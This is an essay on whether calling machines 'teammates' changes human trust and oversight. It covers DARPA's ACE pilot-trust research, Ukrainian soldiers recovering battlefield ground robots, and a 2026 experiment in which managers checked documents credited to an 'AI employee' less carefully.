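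Wynne and Lyons (2018) focus on the user instead. They define "teammate-likeness" as how far an operator sees an autonomous partner as altruistic, benevolent, interdependent, emotive, communicative and synchronised with them, rather than as a tool, which is a detailed version of role perception. A pilot could regard a fighter's autopilot as a tool even if it passed O'Neill's test, and an operator could coax a bomb-disposal robot along like a friend even if it failed.

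The two definitions also lead to different research. Engineers can check a machine's level of autonomy without surveying people, but teammate-likeness includes benevolence, so questionnaires about it overlap with those on affective trust.

### Measuring a pilot's trust during a dogfight

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which has published some of its work on trust. Its aims include measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting human trust in combat autonomy, according to DARPA's *ACE*. The test problem is the dogfight, or close-range air combat. An AI flies the aircraft while the pilot in the cockpit manages the wider battle. Pilots who trust the AI too little will keep watching it and get little else done, but too much trust may lead them to take over too late.

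In August 2020 the winning AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, and in December 2022 ACE's software flew a modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board, as DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports.

The company SoarTech led the first phase of the work on measuring pilots' trust, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. SoarTech's slides on pilots' trust in dogfighting software, *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), describe a procedure in which sensors record the pilot's heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements, and the system logs when the pilot takes over or turns to other tasks. A separate assessor estimates how well the AI will do, based on its record in similar situations. The system then compares the pilot's trust with that estimate and changes the display if they don't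 match.

Taylor took a rule for spotting a mismatch from Okamura and Yamada (2020). It uses three probabilities: the pilot's chance of success when flying by hand (P_man), the AI's chance (P_auto), and the pilot's estimate of the AI's chance (P_trust). The pilot trusts the AI too much if P_trust > P_man > P_auto, and too little if P_trust < P_man < P_auto. These invented figures show how it works:

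| Pilot's own chance | AI's chance | Pilot's estimate of the AI | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 80% | Too much trust |
| 60% | 75% | 50% | Too little trust |
| 60% | 75% | 95% | No mismatch |

The rule catches only the mistakes that lead a pilot to make the wrong choice about who should fly. In the last row, the pilot is right to let the AI fly but greatly overestimates it. This poor calibration could matter in the air, because a pilot who expects the AI to win 95% of the time may not be watching when it starts to lose.

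SoarTech built its display in virtual reality, with cues laid over the usual flight information. One cue showed the AI's assessment of whether it was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive. Another gave the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, and a third showed how hard and in which direction the aircraft was about to turn. Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning proved hard to compute, and the turn indicator wasn't fully working when pilots tried it. The designers also had to slow the display down because the AI's assessment changed several times a second, too fast for pilots to follow.

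Taylor concluded that a system that calibrates trust must sometimes prompt the user to trust it less, a point that a campaign to promote robot teammates would probably leave out.

### Trust in real aircraft

Flight tests followed. DARPA describes test pilots flying in two-seat L-29 jets at the University of Iowa, with cockpit sensors to pick up signs of trust. In a study from the same university, *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), nine pilots each flew nine short combat scenarios. They managed a mission while watching an autonomous agent control their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots switched the agent off, how much they checked on it and how hard they were working, then used questionnaires to validate these signs of trust.

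Such signs can be ambiguous. A pilot may stop checking the agent because he trusts it or because the other task has taken all his attention. Highland and colleagues also left it to later work to determine whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about right. That requires a good estimate of the agent's chance of winning in each situation, which SoarTech found hard to compute.

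Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that guides pilots' attention between watching the autonomy and doing other tasks. ACE partly funded the study. The pilots flew real combat manoeuvres, but the researchers simulated the AI's control of the aircraft. With the system on, the pilots did their tasks better, had a lower mental workload and trusted the autonomy more. This is good evidence that an interface can improve performance and increase trust together. It doesn't show whether the added trust was deserved, since that depends on how good the AI is.

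By April 2024, AI agents had flown a modified F-16 in live dogfights. Officials called the results impressive but declined to give Breaking Defense (2024) the win-loss record, citing national security, so outsiders can't easily find out how well the agents performed.

### Directing several uncrewed aircraft at once

The US Air Force also plans to send uncrewed aircraft, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, into battle alongside crewed fighters. A pilot would give them general orders and leave them to work out the details. TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* reports that how the pilot should direct them is still under discussion. It describes a trial in which a controller in one jet directed two AI-flown jets against simulated enemies.

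Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, studied the problem for the defence contractor CAE in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet in the cockpit showed a confidence score, based on the aircraft's combined sensor data, that each contact was a real target and not a decoy. Participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. In three of the four missions at least some of the scores were misleading, but participants could check them against each aircraft's own sensor readings. The experimenters also raised the workload in half the missions by having some fishing boats turn hostile.

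Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the same tablet, and the scale blinked if they hadn't used it for 45 seconds. Scielzo and Lin found that the ratings were a useful guide to trust. The method is inexpensive and works during a mission, but repeatedly asking people whether they trust a machine may prompt them to check it more than they would in combat. The bodily measurements were less successful because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors and much of the data was lost.

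A pilot with several machines must also avoid blaming all of them for one machine's mistakes. In Shaw's experiment with students, one unreliable drone somewhat harmed their performance with the reliable ones. Experienced fighter pilots seem to cope better. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which pilots monitored four uncrewed aircraft, and an unreliable one did not significantly lower their trust in the others. Training may explain the difference, but the experiments also used different tasks.

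The UK Ministry of Defence considered training a large part of building trust. It listed four influences on trust: understanding how a machine works, being able to predict it, having seen it work often, and the conditions of use. It recommended exercises against thinking opponents, in which people learn the AI's limits and the AI adapts to them as individuals. Experts in the 2023 survey similarly said that understanding an agent's training and decision logic would raise their trust, and that actions that surprised or confused human team members would lower it.

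A person can also attend to only so many machines. In British trials in 2016, operators could handle four or five systems if none needed close attention. The ministry cited other trials which found that one person could control a swarm of 80 or more drones if the swarm appeared on the screen as a single object. Because that interface hides the individual machines, the operator probably could not regard each one as a teammate.

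### The case against the word, and the replies

Ben Shneiderman objects to "teammate" because it leads users to expect too much. Users who expect a perfect partner may be "misled, deceived, and disappointed", in a phrase the National Academies committee quotes. He prefers terms such as "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and people stay in control. Groom and Nass had made a similar point about expectations in 2007.

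Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson raised a different objection in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), arguing that "collaboration" suggests partners of similar standing who can both form intentions and bear moral responsibility. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues a goal, but people choose the goal, and their interests may differ from the user's. A user who thinks of the machine as a co-worker may forget this and trust it as they would a peer. In an army, the language could also blur responsibility. If a machine called a "teammate" fires on the wrong vehicle, the word suggests that the machine shares the blame, even though it can't be held accountable.

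Replying to Shneiderman, the committee accepted that the AI systems of the time fell well short of good teammates, but thought designers should know what they were aiming for. Armed forces have long worked with dogs and other animals, so a military teammate need not be human. In the committee's view, calling a machine a teammate doesn't make it a person's equal in authority or responsibility, or justify humanlike features, which the National Academies report calls misleading. The committee also argued that coordination matters more as machines become more capable, and that decades of research on teams can help designers provide it.

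That last argument is a good reason to study teamwork, but a weaker reason to use the word with soldiers. Engineers could build a machine that explains itself, anticipates its operator's needs and accepts new orders, and still sell it as a supertool. The comparison with animals is also awkward for the committee, because although it shows that people can work well with a partner that isn't human, dog handlers refuse to think of their dogs as equipment. If teaming with machines resembled teaming with dogs, armies would have to expect soldiers to grow attached to their machines as well as coordinate with them.

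The committee noted a general agreement among researchers that people should be in charge of human-AI teams, and the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that judging risk would remain a human responsibility. The ministry also saw how this could fail. If an AI filters information until only one option looks reasonable, the operator approves it and appears to have made a decision that the machine made. This could happen even if everyone calls the machine a tool, so changing what people call it wouldn't remove the problem.

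Misplaced trust doesn't depend on the word either. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* gives the example of drivers who died in partly automated cars after they stopped watching the road. They believed the system was good enough to leave alone, despite what the manufacturer had told them. Their trust may have come more from the cars driving smoothly on most journeys than from how the cars were described.

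### Whether anyone tested the word itself

None of the published trials described here compared the same machine under two names. Highland and colleagues looked for signs of trust across flight scenarios, Smith and Schnell compared flights with and without their attention system, and Scielzo and Lin varied accuracy and workload. Scielzo and Lin wrote of a shift from "tools to teammates", but didn't describe the aircraft as tools to one group and as teammates to another. Their results therefore concern confidence scores and workload, and would probably have been much the same if nobody had mentioned teams.

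The wider literature has a similar gap. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies from 2007 to 2024 that had human participants. Most of the research examined how people and machines divide roles, coordinate and come to understand each other. Much less of it examined how a team forms and acquires an identity, where a label would be most likely to matter. The review covered journals and conferences on human-computer interaction, so it may have missed some military work.

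Walliser's experiment with the ship-defence game is the closest military research has come to a test. Its "teammate" instructions raised reported trust, but they also asked players to aim for the best team performance. The instruments developed for air combat would allow a much better experiment. Half the pilots could be told the AI was a wingman and half that it was an autopilot, with identical displays and identical facts about its record. Researchers could then compare how often each group checked on the AI and how quickly they took over when it began to lose.

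### Teammates that armies expect to lose

The UK Ministry of Defence expected cheap, smart machines to make a force more resilient by "absorbing casualties" on a scale that would be neither viable nor desirable with people alone. It also wanted to use them in large numbers to overwhelm an enemy's defences. Armies normally use "casualties" for people, but here the word describes machine losses that planners accept in advance. The ministry proposed judging the quality of the whole force instead of each machine, so that losing one need not matter much if the rest can still do the job.

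This treats a machine differently from a human team member, whose life a commander may risk but doesn't plan to use up. Other countries may draw the same distinction. The ministry described how the Chinese navy pulled an American underwater drone from the sea and returned it five days later. It thought the uncertain legal status of such vessels had probably led the Chinese to treat the drone differently from a crewed warship.

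Soldiers' feelings could still interfere with these plans, as could the machines' price and usefulness. The bomb-disposal technicians Carpenter interviewed grew fond of particular robots over months of use, and the ministry's advice on training relied on familiarity because the ministry regarded trust as partly emotional. But it also recommended keeping uncrewed systems in a shared pool, so that whichever operator was best placed could take control of one and then release it. An operator who uses a different drone every hour has little chance to grow attached to any of them.

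These recommendations are compatible if the familiar part is software and the expendable part is hardware. A pilot might train for years with one AI assistant while it directs and loses a long series of aircraft. This is harder with ground robots, because their operators often work with a single machine, learn its quirks and know roughly where it broke down. Soldiers in Ukraine have gone out to recover some of these robots.

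## Whether soldiers take risks to save robots, 2018 to 2026

People give up very little when they sign a petition for a robot or choose a softer blast of noise for it. Armies worry that soldiers will protect robots in more serious ways, by holding one back from a necessary job or going into danger to fetch one. A group at the US Air Force Academy tried to measure this in a simulation. More recently, soldiers in Ukraine have repeatedly gone into danger to recover robots, though their reasons are harder to establish.

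### The Air Force Academy simulation

James Wen of the academy and his colleagues studied whether empathy for a robot is a passing reaction or changes what people go on to do (Wen, Stewart and colleagues, 2018, *Band of brothers and bolts*). Earlier researchers had taken their measurements at the end of a trial, but Wen's team set out to measure behaviour over time. Their preliminary results suggested that empathy for a robot companion could change people's behaviour enough to affect their ability to fulfil a mission.

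Participants did a range of simulated tasks with either a personified or a non-personified robot. Those with the personified robot were 12% less likely to put it at risk of destruction, according to the University of South Australia (2019), where co-author Mark Billinghurst was a professor. They did more of the work themselves and accepted more personal risk instead. If the 12% is a relative difference, participants would have put the personified robot at risk 44 times for every 50 times they did so with the non-personified one.

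The university didn't give the number of participants or a margin of error with this figure, so its reliability is hard to judge. The university also didn't explain how the researchers had personified the robot. Wen and colleagues described the empathy as "induced" and built on studies in which people had watched a robot appear to suffer, so the result may not apply to a robot that has only a name or the label "teammate".

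Participants who used their robots sparingly or not at all achieved about as much overall as those who used them more, because they worked harder. Billinghurst treated this as a warning, since hesitation or extra work could be dangerous in combat. But participants chose how much to use the robot, and more capable participants may have been more willing to do without it. The personal risk was also simulated, so players may have accepted it because losing a simulated life has no real consequences, or because they saw the robot's personality as a hint that the game rewards keeping it alive.

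Even if the effect is real, empathy may not be its only cause, because according to the university, making robots more human also inflates the value military personnel place on them. Most of the same researchers presented a companion paper, *He who hesitates is lost (...in thoughts over a robot)*, that April, so it isn't an independent repeat of the experiment.

### From rare machines to a thousand missions a day

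When Wen's group ran its simulation, few soldiers outside bomb disposal worked with ground robots. Ukrainian industry delivered about 2,000 to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to Jorge Rivero for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Defense News (2026) reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry contracted another 25,000 in the first half of 2026.

The robots completed 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, about 1,000 a day, up from 7,511 in January and 14,059 in May, according to ministry figures in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The main reason is the "kill zone", a wide strip along the front where small explosive drones attack almost anything that moves. Ordinary vehicles can no longer make supply runs or collect the wounded there, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete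 over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Rivero writes that robots handled 90% of logistics in the contested cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad.

### Going back for a damaged robot

In March 2026 Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade posted a video of its soldiers recovering a damaged robot from the outskirts of Pokrovsk. The brigade wrote that "Ground robotic systems are our brothers-in-arms on the battlefield" and added that it did not leave the injured or damaged behind (translated in Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated*). In the video, a soldier points to a broken wheel and says that "one limb has been amputated", but that the robot will more or less live and work.

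The same statement gave more practical reasons. The brigade called the robots expensive and said they often ended up expendable. Litnarovych's *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their "Wounded" Robot Comrade From the Frontline* quotes the brigade as saying that the robots "still have missions to complete and more lives to save". Ukrinform's *Ukrainian troops show evacuation of damaged ground robots from outskirts of Pokrovsk* includes another line, "But we value our resources."

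In October 2026 the 91st Separate Anti-Tank Battalion sent a large robot to collect a smaller one that could no longer move. UA.News' *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV* reports that a soldier with the call sign Abkhaz went into the danger zone with the larger robot, set up the loading ramps and got the damaged one aboard. Jammers and interceptor drones protected him, and he returned safely.

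The Azov Brigade has a squad whose main job is recovering robots. Its leader, whose call sign means "Lizard", described the work in 24 Канал's *Все удивлялись, как нам это удалось*, an interview published in July 2026. On his first recovery, he and another soldier walked about 10 kilometres to a robot that had overturned four or five kilometres from the line of contact. They dragged it into some bushes, repaired it and drove it back. On another trip the squad collected three broken-down robots and shot at Russian drones on the way.

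The riskiest recovery he described was from a position where a Russian attack had killed one of his comrades. The survivors moved out and left a robot in a garage. A glide bomb then destroyed the garage but not the robot. The squad waited for wind and cloud, which make drones harder to fly, then drove in. Their radio failed, and they had to make the position safe because it held an ammunition store. He said soldiers watching through drones were often amazed at what the squad did.

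### "Just a machine"

Other soldiers talk about robots as expendable. Indyukhova (2026) describes in *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* watching a unit near Kupiansk send out a supply robot nicknamed Dream. A Russian drone hit it on the way, and its cargo caught fire. The unit's commander, Scrooge, called Dream an "experienced fighter" with two "wounds" and said mechanics could probably repair it. He then said, "It's just a machine," and added that the main thing was that no people died. Like Jed, the Navy technician Carpenter interviewed, Scrooge talked about the robot as a comrade but did not treat its loss as a comrade's death.

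In 24 Канал's *Через рік ми не впізнаємо НРК*, the deputy commander of Azov's robot company said that he would rather send a robot than have his people "catch" explosive drones. He said that a robot costs money and takes time to prepare, but is only rough metal with electronics, not a person or one of his soldiers. His mechanics repair a recovered robot if most of it still works, and salvage the batteries if nothing else has survived.

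Yevhenii Lesin, deputy commander of the 412th Brigade, told a conference in Lviv that an autonomous system is "a tool designed to lift a human's burden", Defense News reports. Another commander likes to tell his soldiers that each destroyed robot means, above all, that a comrade's life was saved, according to Урядовий кур’єр's *Командир відділення НРК «Лагідний»: «Це не про техніку, а про відповідальність»*.

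Units have also acted on this view. Online.ua's *Operation "Tvis". NRK helped medics save the life of a Ukrainian fighter* describes how Ukrainian units rescued a wounded man who lay behind Russian positions. They lost two robots before reaching him on the eleventh attempt, and the medical battalion said it didn't matter how much equipment a rescue took. An AFP report in The Standard found that failed evacuations weighed heavily on robot pilots because of the people who died.

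Soldiers can still be attached to a robot they are willing to lose. Recoveries like Azov's, in which soldiers risk their lives for a machine with nobody on board, are harder to interpret.

### Whether the next mission justifies the risk

Soldiers who put themselves in danger for a robot may be trying to save people. The leader of Azov's recovery squad said his squad saves robots because robots save people. If nobody recovered them, he said, supplies would run short and the brigade couldn't defend itself. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%. That is the military's own figure and an upper limit, but soldiers who believe it have a strong reason to recover a robot.

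Whether the reason is good enough depends on how many spare robots the unit has. Suppose two soldiers go to recover a robot and each has a 2% chance of dying. On average, the trip costs 0.04 lives. Once repaired, the robot would make ten more supply runs. Without it, two soldiers would have to carry the supplies each time, each with a 1% chance of dying, so ten runs would cost 0.2 lives. The recovery is worth the risk. But if a replacement robot arrives after the first run, the recovery saves only 0.02 lives and costs 0.04. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the recovery and repair always succeed.)

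Ukrainian units seem to fall between these two cases. 24 Канал reported in its interview with the squad leader that the robots' tasks were growing faster than their numbers, which made each robot more valuable. The commander of the Da Vinci Wolves' robot service said in 24 Канал's *Ми починали фактично з нуля, зараз у нас колосальний розвиток* (2026) that he had slightly fewer robots than he wanted. He wanted enough in reserve that nobody would have to wonder what to do if one burned. For now, he said, they rarely lacked a robot for a supply run.

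Replacing a robot also takes time. Azov's mechanics can prepare some models in two days but need a week or two for others. Repairs are faster than they were in Afghanistan, according to Rivero, who drove a TALON robot there daily as a bomb-disposal technician. His colleagues sent broken robots back to factories in Massachusetts, whereas Ukrainian workshops near the front often repair them within hours. This faster repair makes a damaged robot worth more risk to recover.

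### Price, capture, publicity and affection

Price alone is a weaker reason to risk a life. Andrii Fonta, chief engineer of a robot battalion in the 93rd Brigade, said in УНІАН's *Робот може коштувати до 9 млн грн* that a robot can cost up to 9 million hryvnias, roughly $200,000, but that this is incomparably cheaper than a human life. Still, units have a material incentive to keep their robots running. The Kyiv Independent reports that successful missions earn them points to spend on equipment.

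The 93rd Brigade also uses robots to collect damaged drones and other robots. NextGen Defense says this saves motors and electronics that the brigade might otherwise have to abandon or the Russians might capture. According to Euromaidan Press, the items to be collected include high-value equipment that "cannot be left for the enemy". Soldiers do want to keep robots from the enemy, but that doesn't fully explain why they would drive one home for repair, because they could often destroy it where it stood.

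The brigade used a robot for this job to keep its people out of danger. Asia Times describes another unit's recovery robot, "Mr. Hook", which towed a broken-down robot home with a hook welded to its body. If soldiers went to recover robots mainly out of devotion, a unit with such a machine would still sometimes send people unnecessarily, and none of these accounts describes that.

Publicity probably explains the language units use about robots better than it explains the risks soldiers take to recover them. The 25th Brigade called its robots "brothers-in-arms" in a post that accompanied a video, and remarked that people had rarely seen such footage. Azov's squad leader said that nearly every recovery produced footage. But his comrades need drones overhead to watch for attacks, so they would have much of it even if they never planned to publish it. Units choose which videos to release and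 have little reason to publicise the deaths of soldiers trying to reach a robot, so these accounts can't show how often soldiers die this way.

The evidence for affection is mostly names and jokes. The Azov squad leader jokingly calls one robot, which soldiers have recovered four times, a "veteran". 24 Канал's journalist, not the squad leader, added that the robot apparently understood how much important work lay ahead. Fonta said that manufacturers usually name the robots and soldiers sometimes rename them. His examples were "Marauder", which could haul almost anything back to base, and "Rubber", which had rubber tracks. Names like these may be practical descriptions rather than signs of affection.

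People outside the team have also recovered robots. Militarnyi reports that civilians helped the Kraken unit find and retrieve a robot from no man's land after an explosive device had damaged it. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) describes two local people on bicycles hauling another robot out of the mud in November 2026. They may have acted out of loyalty to the army or simple helpfulness. They hadn't spent months with the robot, so people can rescue a robot without the kind of attachment Carpenter described.

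The best explanation for most of these recoveries is that soldiers needed the robots for their next missions, and shortages made that need more urgent. This fits what soldiers say and why they strip some robots for parts. It also explains why the same company can call robots rough metal and still risk people to retrieve them. Attachment could still tip a close decision, such as whether to go tonight or wait for cloud cover. Published stories are unlikely to reveal that, because a soldier who went early out of fondness could give the same practical reasons as everyone else.

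### Records that could separate the motives

Brigades could learn more by recording every breakdown, including those where nobody attempted a recovery. The record would need the robot's model, price, age, name and condition, its distance from Russian positions, and how many spares the unit had. It should also show whether people or machines went, what danger they faced and whether anyone filmed them. Each motive predicts a different pattern:

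| Motive | Robots that soldiers should try hardest to recover | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Those with names or long service, even if beyond repair | No extra effort for them once value and danger are equal |
| Price | Expensive ones, even if the unit has spares | Equal effort for cheap and expensive robots |
| The next mission | Repairable ones, especially if the unit has no spare | No fall in attempts when replacements arrive |
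| Keeping it from the enemy | Those that the Russians could reach or learn most from | Risky recoveries where destroying the robot was easy |
| Publicity | Those whose recovery would make good footage | Equal effort when nobody is filming |

Part of this record already exists, because Ukrainian units earn points by logging successful robot missions in Delta, the military's battlefield information system. But a list of successes leaves out many of the robots that broke down and never came back, which are the ones that matter most here.

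Researchers would need to account carefully for a robot's age. Soldiers may abandon an old robot because it has fewer missions left, or fetch it because its operator knows its quirks. Recovered robots also stay in service longer. The Azov "veteran" has a long history because soldiers went back for it four times, so a simple comparison could make it look as if they went back because of its history. Researchers would have to compare robots at the moment each one broke down, using only what had happened to it by then.

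Names raise a similar problem, because soldiers may name the robots they already like or expect to keep. A brigade could solve it by painting names on half of its new robots, chosen at random, and numbers on the rest. To test the role label separately, it could introduce the robot as a member of the team to randomly chosen crews and as equipment to the others. Commanders would still decide whether a recovery was worth the danger, but before answering they could record how strongly the crew had asked to go. If crews pressed harder to recover named robots than numbered ones of the same model, with the same number of spares, price and scarcity would be poor explanations for the difference.

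## AI software called a teammate or employee, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can easily assign labels to office software at random, which commanders in a war are unlikely to let them do with military robots. For example, researchers can give managers the same document, tell some that an AI tool wrote it and others that an AI employee did, and count the mistakes each group finds.

Microsoft has advertised AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own, as a way to "scale your team". The bank BNY Mellon reports having "digital employees", and Amazon has promised "intelligent teammates". *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) collects these examples and reports a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these managers, 31% said their leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on a chart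 of its staff or workflow. The managers came from a commercial network of experts, so the figures may not hold for companies in general.

The researchers illustrate the practice with an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger. It has a job title, a place on the finance team's organization chart and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and recommends which invoices to pay, but a human manager must approve each payment. Another company could run the same software as an ordinary tool.

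### The same documents from a tool, ALEX-3 or Alex

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets.

Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of who had written the drafts. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool, others that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. Most later said correctly who had written the documents, including about 89% of the ALEX-3 group and 76% of the tool group.

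The main measure of checking, called F1, combines recall, the share of the errors that a manager caught, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. Precision is 0.70 (7 of 10), recall is 0.35 (7 of 20) and F1 is 0.47. Flagging everything would raise recall but sharply lower precision.

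The managers also decided whether to ask for a second reviewer, though an unnecessary request would count against them. They divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI.

| Measure | Average with "AI tool" | Effect of "AI employee" on all managers | Effect where AI was not on the chart | Effect where AI was on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (0 to 1) | 0.48 | −0.003 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
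| Asked for a second reviewer | 46% | +2.2 points | −3.1 points | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility placed on themselves | 59% | −1.5 points | +0.5 points | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility placed on the AI | 14% | +3.1 points | +1.7 points | +8.4 points |

Across all managers, none of the effects was statistically significant. Where AI was already on the chart, though, managers who read about ALEX-3 caught about 30% of the errors, compared with 37% for those who read about a tool. Their F1 was 0.07 lower, a drop of 16% from an average of 0.44. Requests for a second reviewer were also more common, at 72% compared with 50%.

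### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The result that attracted attention therefore comes from a minority of the managers. If they made up 23% of the final sample, as they did of the survey, there were about 190 of them, or roughly 60 for each description of the author. The draft's figures imply p-values of about 0.03 for the difference in F1 effects between managers with and without AI on their charts, and about 0.004 for the difference in requests for review. The p-values for the two measures of responsibility are about 0.06 and 0.07, so the evidence that blame shifts specifically in these companies is weaker.

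It matters whether the researchers planned this subgroup comparison in advance. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), dates from three days before the experiment began. It lists the main outcomes and three characteristics that the researchers balanced across the groups: the manager's field, how often they reviewed other people's work and how much they used AI. It doesn't mention organisation charts, but the detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it included the comparison. Wiles and colleagues do give a theoretical reason for the comparison, saying that "employee" will sound like empty talk unless the company has made the role official.

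They also checked whether some other difference between the managers could explain the chart's apparent effect. Splitting the managers by daily AI use, company size or whether they worked in technology did not produce the same pattern. But blame didn't depend only on the chart. At companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, managers placed 5.5 points more responsibility on ALEX-3 than on the tool.

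Managers who reported AI on their company's organization chart were also more likely than the others to say that the company presented AI as a tool (76% against 56%), that it presented AI as a teammate (51% against 24%) and that it discouraged the use of AI (18% against 9%). Large companies can send mixed messages, but some of these managers may just have agreed with whatever statements they were shown. If so, random assignment would still make the comparison among them fair, but the result would apply less to companies that give AI an official role and more to people who answer surveys carelessly.

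The descriptions of who wrote the documents also differed by more than a label. Managers in the tool group read "you used an AI tool" and that they had only recently started using it. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had drafted the documents itself. A manager might reasonably check an unfamiliar tool more closely, or feel more responsible for a draft he had made with it. Time on the team can't fully explain the difference in checking, because the human Alex had been there just as long and managers did not check his work significantly less than the tool's. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the word "employee" from the effect of being told who did the drafting.

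### Why the press reported 18%

Many readers learned of the study from press reports that gave a larger number and left out the qualification. In *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, O’Donnell (2026) reported in MIT Technology Review that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee", but didn't mention that this applied only to some of them. Fortune (2026) also described the drop as a general result.

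O'Donnell's 18% may refer to recall instead of F1. The March draft's rounded recall figures imply a fall of about 19%, while the 16% is for F1. A version of the paper dated 1 July has a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. According to Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, this version keeps the 16% figure for managers with AI on the org chart, and the label barely affected most other managers. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) and Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a summary for an MIT research initiative, reported both the small overall difference and the larger one in the subgroup.

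### Whether managers were passing the buck

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the managers were "sort of passing the buck" and creating more work for somebody else. That fairly describes the extra requests for review, but many of them were sensible. Managers who asked for a second reviewer gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Where AI was on the chart, managers who read about ALEX-3 made the rewarded choice about 17 percentage points more often than those who read about a tool, partly because the ALEX-3 group had caught so few errors that asking was usually right.

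A second reviewer may also make up for the first one's weaker checking. This example starts with 100 errors and assumes that a second reviewer catches 37% of those the first one misses, and that managers who ask for a second reviewer check as well as those who don't.

| | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the manager catches | 37 | 30 |
| Chance that a second person reviews the work | 50% | 72% |
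| Errors the second person catches, on average | 12 | 19 |
| Total caught | 49 | 49 |

On these assumptions, the company catches as many errors as before but pays for more reviews. If the second reviewer is also less careful when told an AI employee wrote the document, and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total caught falls to 45. The experiment recorded requests for review but had no second reviewers, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

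Wiles and colleagues attribute the weaker checking to a shift in responsibility. Someone who uses a spreadsheet expects to answer for its mistakes, whereas a manager who supervises an employee can blame the employee. A company can't fully transfer responsibility to an AI, because it can't discipline the software or dock its pay. One manager told the researchers that a mistake by the AI is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". According to Krass, people at another company ask why "Kevin", an AI agent, made a mistake.

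Managers did not seem to treat ALEX-3 simply as a junior colleague. They were 23 points more likely to recommend giving some decision-making authority to an assistant like the human Alex than to one like the tool. For an assistant like ALEX-3, the difference was 6 points and could have been due to chance. Managers seem to have shifted some of the blame for the work to the AI without being ready to give it much more authority over that work.

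Working with an AI can also make a person seem more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that when a company pairs an employee with an AI for decisions such as lending or hiring, the employee may carry a disproportionate share of the perceived responsibility. Both this effect and the shift that Wiles and her colleagues found could occur if managers hold the AI responsible while customers or senior executives hold the managers responsible. Managers would then check less and still take the blame. The 2004 experiment with the robot Chip had already found that people felt less responsible for work they did with a more human-like machine.

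### A label that may help and hurt acceptance at once

An average near zero, like the one for all the managers, can mean that a label does nothing or that it has two effects that cancel each other out. Three studies published together in *Human Factors* in 2026 found a possible example of the second. The researchers had expected the word "teammate" to make people more accepting of AI by making it seem to have more of a mind. They had not predicted that the word might also reduce acceptance.

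The first study surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Those who saw their AI as more of a teammate also attributed more of a mind to it, and this link was stronger than for those who saw it as a tool. People who attributed more agency to the AI found it more useful and easier to use. Those who attributed more conscious experience to it had more affective trust in it, meaning they felt it cared about their interests. Because the survey didn't manipulate these perceptions, it couldn't show what caused them.

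In the second study, 485 students read about a newcomer joining their team. The newcomer was either a person or an AI, and the text called it a "teammate" or a "support". On average, students rated the AI's agency 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). Their ratings of its conscious experience hardly differed (2.73 and 2.56). Calling a person a teammate instead of a support made no detectable difference to either rating, perhaps because readers already know that people have minds.

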